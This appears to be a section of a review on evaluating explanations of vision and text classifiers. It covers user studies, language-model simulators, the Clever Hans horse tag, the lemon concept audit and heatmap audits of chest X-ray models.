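Evidence from outside image classification is another reason for caution. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) tested explanations of models that classified film reviews or predicted incomes from census records. They collected more than 2,100 answers from 32 undergraduates. One condition combined four kinds of explanation: feature scores from LIME, simple rules, similar examples, and changes to the input that would alter the prediction.

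Participants rated the combined explanation among the best, but it did not clearly help them predict the models' outputs. Their accuracy changed by 3.8 points for the reviews and 0.3 points for the incomes, and neither change was statistically significant. LIME alone improved accuracy on the incomes by 11 points.

The confidence intervals for the combined explanation extended more than 10 points in either direction, so it may have helped moderately or done some harm. None of the explanations used concepts from inside a network. Colin and colleagues also point out that participants made predictions before seeing the explanations and again afterward, so practice could have affected the results. Still, Hase and Bansal found no sign that people's ratings predicted how much an explanation would help them, so people may like a combination that doesn't help.

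A 2022 study by Sixt and colleagues, which Colin and colleagues describe, found less support for concept-based explanations with images. The researchers asked participants to identify the features that biased a network, using artificial images in which they controlled those features. Participants who saw either concept-based explanations or explanations that showed altered versions of an image were no more accurate than those who saw no explanation.

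### How many concepts people can use

Even a good set of concepts can be too large for people to use easily. *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (2022), in which Ramaswamy and colleagues criticised the dependence on probe datasets, also reports experiments on this question. Participants had to recognise concepts in images and use explanations to predict a model's output. The experiments measured how participants' performance and the time they took changed with the number of concepts, and how they weighed simplicity against accuracy in an explanation.

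The paper concludes that people can work with at most 32 concepts. Several existing methods used far more. One type of network that predicts through labelled concepts used 112, a method that explains scenes used 660, and two others used all 1,197 labelled concepts in the Broden collection.

The limit applies only to what a person has to read, so a method may store more than it shows. Selecting the most important concepts keeps the explanation short but leaves out some of what the network used.

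The figure of 32 is not a target either. CRAFT produced both the successful husky explanation and the unsuccessful fox explanation, so a manageable set of concepts is not necessarily useful. People may also cope with more concepts when they are familiar, such as "wheel" and "headlight", than when people have to work out what each one means from a few image crops.

### Studies from 2025 and 2026

Few recent experiments on concepts in vision models continue the work on predicting outputs. The closest is in *VisionLogic*, which tests its own concepts alongside those from ACE and CRAFT. Participants recruited through Prolific, a website for research studies, first had to pass a practice session. They then studied sets of 5, 10 and 15 images with explanations and the model's predictions, and took a test on seven new images after each set.

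All three methods marked concepts with rectangular boxes. The concepts themselves are therefore easier to compare, because differences in display no longer favour one method. But the boxes replaced CRAFT's own maps, so the experiment could not test whether those maps add anything to CRAFT's concepts.

Other studies test whether people recognise the concepts. In *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* (2025), 72 people each answered 18 questions. They picked out an image that did not belong to a concept, chose another that did, and named concepts in one or two words. These tasks can reveal an incoherent concept, but a person may recognise "snow" without knowing how it affects the prediction.

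*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a study of two concepts from an SAE trained on the vision network DINO's activations for bird photographs. One concept responded mainly to bare branches and the other to water. The 21 initial participants saw five images for each concept, with scores for how strongly it responded to each patch. They described the concept and then predicted its responses on other images. This measures how well people can simulate a concept, not the whole network. Participants took 25 minutes on average for the two concepts, so testing a dictionary of thousands this way would be impractical.

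*TraCE* (2026) reports a study of video explanations in which 50 participants each answered 57 questions. The study tested whether concepts that follow a movement over time help people understand a model's predictions better than other explanations do, and whether people can recognise the movement. Because these concepts describe motion, the study is only indirectly relevant to explanations of photographs.

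For image classifiers, the CRAFT experiment therefore remains the main test of whether maps add to concepts.

### Language models as participants

Replacing people with language models makes much larger experiments possible. *ConSim* covers 24,560 combinations of settings with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, for about $7. The models being explained are all text classifiers, which label biographies by profession, film reviews as positive or negative, and tweets by emotion.

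The language model, called the simulator, first gets a description of the task and a list of the concepts that matter for each class. A concept usually appears as the five words that activate it most. The simulator may then see examples with the classifier's predictions and the concepts behind them. Finally, it predicts the classifier's output for new texts without any explanation. The score is the share of predictions it gets right.

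Concepts from non-negative matrix factorisation ranked first overall, followed by those from sparse autoencoders and independent component analysis. Principal component analysis and singular value decomposition ranked below giving no explanation. A smaller experiment with two versions of Google's Gemini 1.5 produced similar rankings.

Explanations made no measurable difference when the simulator, GPT-4o-mini, saw the real class names, because it could already recognise a surgeon from a biography. The developers therefore replaced names such as "surgeon" with labels such as "Class_0", and explanations then clearly improved the scores. Adding concept scores for individual examples did not seem to help once the simulator had the concepts for each class.

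*ConSim* says that no earlier work had applied simulatability to concept-based explanations, but the CRAFT experiments had already done so with people. It acknowledges that there is no proof that people would rank the methods in the same order.

Antonin Poché, the lead author of that work, later examined the method's weaknesses with Jourdan and other colleagues in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026). They repeated the experiments with newer simulators and added two other kinds of explanation, word attributions and written reasons. All the inputs were again texts. The ranking of the concept methods stayed broadly the same, but they also found two ways for a simulator to score well without learning how the classifier works.

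One way to predict a classifier's output without an explanation is to do the classification task directly. Some simulators received only a description of the task and the class names, with no examples, predictions or explanations, and still scored above 70% on several datasets. Half the classifier's test predictions were wrong, so always giving the true answer would score only 50%, and a score of 70% requires matching at least 40% of the classifier's errors. The simulators may have found the same texts confusing.

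On average, explanations slightly improved the scores of three of the four simulators. For one group of professions, singular value decomposition described the class "dentist" with words that counted as evidence against it, such as "Professor" and "Faculty". An SAE described it with words that counted as evidence for it, "Dentistry" and "teeth". Both sets led to an average score of 71.2%. Explicitly telling the simulator to imitate the classifier generally lowered its scores.

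The second shortcut appears when the class names are hidden. Poché and colleagues created a deliberately useless explanation in which each concept was just the name of a class. The concept for a prediction of "Class_0", for example, was "surgeon". The simulator could learn from this what the label meant, but not how the classifier recognised surgeons. This explanation scored higher than every real concept method, so some of the benefit that *ConSim* found with hidden names may have come from explanations that revealed the labels.

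Poché and colleagues do not claim that simulators never use explanations. Explanations helped most clearly on a dataset of similar emotions, such as anger and annoyance, where the simulators could not easily find the answer on their own. The simulators also had at most 15 billion parameters and did not use step-by-step reasoning, so larger models might behave differently. Poché and colleagues recommend harder or unfamiliar tasks, more examples of the classifier's errors, and a comparison with an explanation that reveals only the class names.

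Neither study tested images, but a simulator that can see could also recognise the animal on its own. The human experiments guarded against this in the husky and fox scenarios by making half of the network's predictions wrong. The text results suggest that this safeguard may not be enough if the simulator and the network tend to make the same mistakes. Measuring how much of the score comes from the explanation still requires a group that sees no explanation, like the one in Colin and colleagues' experiment.

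## What has been found when real models were examined

Controlled user studies test whether explanations help people with tasks that researchers have prepared. People who develop or buy a model often want to know instead whether it relies on something it should not. An explanation can point to a suspicious cue, but confirming that the model relies on it requires changing the cue, leaving the rest of the image alone and checking whether the output changes.

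### A copyright tag in pictures of horses

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, examined a classifier for PASCAL VOC, a competition in recognising objects in photographs. It was a Fisher vector classifier rather than a deep network. This older design summarises many small patches of an image in one long vector and passes the vector to a simple classifier. Layer-wise relevance propagation also works on such models, and for some pictures of horses its heatmap marked a line of text at the edge of the photograph, naming the picture's source, instead of the animal. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag.

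The researchers confirmed the finding by editing pictures. When they removed the tag from a picture of a horse, the classifier no longer recognised the horse. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a car, the classifier changed its label from "car" to "horse".

*Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) traces the tags to Flickr, where the organisers had collected the photographs automatically and where pictures of horses very often carried a copyright watermark. Neither the organisers nor the participants noticed for many years. The problem could not show up in the accuracy scores because the test pictures came from the same source, so the tag was as useful in testing as in training. The chapter names such models after Clever Hans, a horse that became famous around 1900 for supposedly being able to count, and says they will fail on horses without a copyright sign.

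The tag was easy to see in a heatmap because it was small and separate from the horse. Cues with a fixed position are also easier to find in a large collection. Lapuschkin and colleagues grouped heatmaps with similar layouts, and pictures with the tag formed separate clusters. The same procedure would be less useful for a texture that can appear anywhere in the picture.

### Cues that share the same pixels

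Knowing which part of an image influenced a model explains much less when several possible cues occupy the same place. When a ResNet50 labelled an astronaut "shovel", the heatmap marked parts of the picture but didn't explain the error, whereas CRAFT's concepts suggested dirt and ski trousers as the cues.

The evidence is weaker than for the horses. CRAFT measures importance by altering the concept coefficients, which changes the activation, not the photograph. It can show that a direction affects the "shovel" output, but not that the direction stands for ski trousers rather than thick, creased fabric in general. Editing the photograph so that the astronaut wore something smooth and thin would help decide between these interpretations.

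### What a single case can establish

The edits to the horse pictures show that the classifier used the tag, but not how often the same method would miss a tag or mark one that had no effect on the output. To count the misses, researchers need models with cues they planted themselves, like the printed captions in Kim and colleagues' experiments. Counting the false alarms requires testing every suspicious cue the method suggests.

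Published cases are a poor guide to how often attribution methods work, because successes are more likely to be published. A team whose heatmaps reveal nothing may have little to write about. Suppose 100 teams each examine a model that relies on an artefact, such as a copyright tag, and 20 of them find it. If only those 20 publish, readers see only successes, just as they would if the method had worked every time.

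### The lemon audit

Examining a whole class instead of one striking picture gives some idea of how common a cue is. The audit that Fel and colleagues proposed in 2023 uses concept scores for individual images:

1. Find the concepts for a class and score each of them for every image.
2. Group the images by their most important concept.
3. Calculate each concept's prevalence, which is the share of images in its group.
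4. Calculate its reliability, which is the share of the images in its group that the network classifies correctly.

A "strategic cluster graph" shows the results, with each image as a dot coloured by its leading concept. The UMAP algorithm places images with similar concept scores close together, so the network classified neighbouring images for similar reasons, even if their activations differ.

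The class "lemon" had four concepts: the texture of the peel, the wedge shape of a cut lemon, green objects hanging on a tree, and a "pile of round, yellow objects". Peel texture ranked first in 90% of the images. When the pile of yellow objects ranked first, the network was right only 40% of the time.

An unreliable concept may not account for most of the errors. If peel texture leads in 90 of 100 images, the pile can lead in at most 10, so a reliability of 40% means at most six errors. If the network were 90% accurate on the images led by peel texture, it would make nine errors on them. The reliability of a rare concept may also be based on very few images. In a sample of 50 lemons, the three less common concepts would together lead in only five, and a reliability of 40% could mean two correct answers out of five.

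Prevalence doesn't show when a concept comes a close second. If peel texture contributed 3.1 to the logit and the wedge shape 3.0 in every image, peel texture would have a prevalence of 100% and the wedge shape 0%, although they matter almost equally.

The audit also helps explain the network's mistakes. The network labelled one picture of an orange "lemon", and the most important concept was again peel texture, which the two fruits share. A heatmap over the orange could not have separated its texture from its colour or its round outline. The network also labelled a cathedral roof "lemon", and the most important concept in that case was the wedge shape.

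If peel texture adds 5 to the "lemon" logit for a real lemon, it might add 4 for a similarly pitted orange. This accounts for the orange's high "lemon" score, but "orange" is also an ImageNet class, and peel texture may raise that logit too. Explaining why the model predicted "lemon" rather than "orange" would require attributing the difference between the two logits.

Reliability does not measure how often the model mistakes other objects for lemons. Fel and colleagues describe the images in the graph as lemon samples. If these are all photographs of real lemons, the scores exclude oranges and roofs, and a concept could be highly reliable for lemons while also leading the model to classify many other objects as lemons.

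No intervention on the photographs confirmed either explanation. Most of the crops that illustrate peel texture presumably show yellow peel, so the direction may partly represent colour. One could test this by smoothing the orange's skin in one copy of the picture and changing its colour in another.

Fel and colleagues have published such graphs for all ImageNet classes on a website called Lens. The graphs can suggest further tests. For example, one of the main strategies for "zucchini" involved a zucchini in a vegetable garden, so a further test could measure how much the network relies on the garden.

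### Four models that read chest X-rays

In medicine, researchers can compare heatmaps with the areas that radiologists mark. In October 2026, The New Indian Express reported on an audit of four vision-language models, which generate text from images and text. The audit came from the International Institute of Information Technology in Hyderabad and had been accepted by the medical-imaging conference MICCAI for 2026. Three of the models, MAIRA-2, MedGemma-4B and LLaVA-Med-1.5, are built for medical use, and the fourth, LLaVA-1.5, is a general model.

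*Медицинский ИИ научился рисовать красивые тепловые карты* ("Medical AI has learned to draw beautiful heatmaps"), a 2026 article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that researchers used three public datasets and an additional sample of patients with a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. They automatically scored each heatmap by how well it overlapped with the area that radiologists had marked. MAIRA-2 scored highest, followed by MedGemma and then the two LLaVA models.

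In a study of 124 cases, two radiologists preferred MedGemma's heatmaps to MAIRA-2's. The researchers suggest that a broad heatmap can be more useful than one that fits tightly around an abnormality, because radiologists often need to see the surrounding area to judge the abnormality's extent.

Neither ranking measures faithfulness, because a heatmap can mark the disease and look right to an expert even when the model relies on something else.

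The audit also found that, on typical cases, the heatmaps' overlap scores were no better than those of simple anatomical templates, which mark where a disease usually appears regardless of the particular X-ray. Fluid around the lungs, for example, tends to collect at the bottom, so a template that always marks the bottom of the lungs will often be right. The locations that MAIRA-2 and MedGemma gave for findings depended on the image only in unusual cases.

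The researchers also withheld diagnostic information from the models, and the heatmaps became less accurate. Syed Faizan, the principal investigator, said the models may diagnose first and then use the diagnosis to place the heatmap. This result supports his suggestion, because a name such as "pneumothorax" already indicates where to look, but it does not show which part of the X-ray produced the diagnosis.

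### Hiding parts of the X-ray

Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Attention Without Grounding*, hid small patches of chest X-rays, recorded which ones changed a model's answer, and compared the results with heatmaps of the model's attention. A heatmap is faithful only if the model uses the image and its attention falls on the regions that change the answer when hidden. None of the models they tested, including MedGemma, met both conditions.

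The heatmaps also overlapped no better with the areas radiologists had marked than with shifted or random ones, and no method placed more than 22% of its total score inside the radiologists' outlines. The Hyderabad audit had more favorable results, with MAIRA-2 and MedGemma locating unusual findings, but the studies used different datasets and measures, so they do not directly contradict each other. Hiding small patches can also miss evidence that covers a large area.

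*Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) tests models by hiding the X-ray or swapping it for another, and concludes that some answers may not depend on the image at all. A heatmap over the lungs cannot explain such an answer. Accuracy alone does not show whether a model used the image either. In a small comparison in the same paper, Gemma-4-26B answered 69.0% of the questions correctly, within the range of three individual radiologists (58.8% to 81.3%).

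### Heatmaps for ordinary X-ray classifiers

Image classifiers also have these problems. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) applied Grad-CAM to a convolutional network (DenseNet-121) and a vision transformer (ViT-B/16). It counted how often the heatmap's highest point fell inside the area marked by radiologists.

| Findings tested | DenseNet-121 | ViT-B/16 |
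|---|---|---|
| NIH Clinical Center, United States (191) | 48.7% | 18.8% |
| Stanford Hospital, United States (827) | 54.1% | 36.8% |
| Two hospitals in Vietnam (1,243) | 32.7% | 22.4% |

Radiologists are a useful comparison because people also disagree about outlines. On 520 findings from Stanford, the point radiologists marked as most representative fell inside the outlined area 88.8% of the time, compared with 57.5% for DenseNet-121 and 38.1% for ViT-B/16.

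DenseNet-121 did very well on enlarged hearts, scoring 96.4% on the NIH data. But an anatomical template might also have done well, because the heart is large and always in roughly the same place. The low scores for ViT-B/16 may reflect the explanation method more than the classifier, because Grad-CAM is poorly suited to transformers.

A heatmap that misses the disease can also be correctly showing that a flawed model relies on something else. *Cross-modal triage network* (2026) presents a system that sorts chest X-rays by urgency. Experts graded 116 of its heatmaps and found that 26.7% failed to mark the disease, mostly because they marked pacemaker leads and other medical devices. The system's severity ratings hardly agreed with a radiologist's (0.14 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The system may therefore have relied on the devices, much as the horse classifier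 relied on the copyright tag. But the heatmaps could also have marked bright metal objects that didn't affect the rating. Digitally removing the pacemaker from a copy of the X-ray would test this, just as removing the tag tests the horse classifier.

### Concepts inside radiology models

Developers have also begun to apply concept methods to medical models. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders*, a 2025 workshop paper, examines MAIRA-2, the model with the best overlap score in the Hyderabad audit. The researchers trained a Matryoshka sparse autoencoder on its activations and used another model to describe the resulting concepts, which included pacemakers, tubes, fluid around the lungs and enlarged hearts. They then strengthened or weakened concepts while MAIRA-2 wrote its reports. This changed the text as intended in some cases but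 not in others, so a convincing description of a concept did not guarantee that the concept controlled the output.

In *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026) use anatomical regions as the concepts and test their effect on the answer by intervention. Because each region is a named part of the body with a definite location, the results avoid some of the ambiguity of both heatmaps and lists of concept names.

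Harrison.Rad 1.5 is a model that drafts radiology reports. Its developers found directions for medical concepts in the model's activations, subtracted each direction and measured the effect on the corresponding logit (*Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report*, 2026). The logit fell for every concept they tested, both in chest X-rays and in images of bones and joints. This is direct evidence that the directions affect the output, though it comes from the company that makes the model. It does not show that each direction contains only the named finding, since a direction for "fracture" that also included plaster casts could pass the same test.

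The developers located the concepts with attention maps, which they acknowledge are not faithful explanations by themselves. The maps marked the clinically relevant region in 90.2% of chest X-rays and 78.7% of bone and joint images. The developers reject overlap scores because a model can attend to the right region without tracing the exact outline of a lesion. The objection is reasonable, but a looser criterion also makes it easier for a map to succeed by marking the usual site of a disease. The 90.2% would be easier to interpret alongside an anatomical template's score on the same X-rays.
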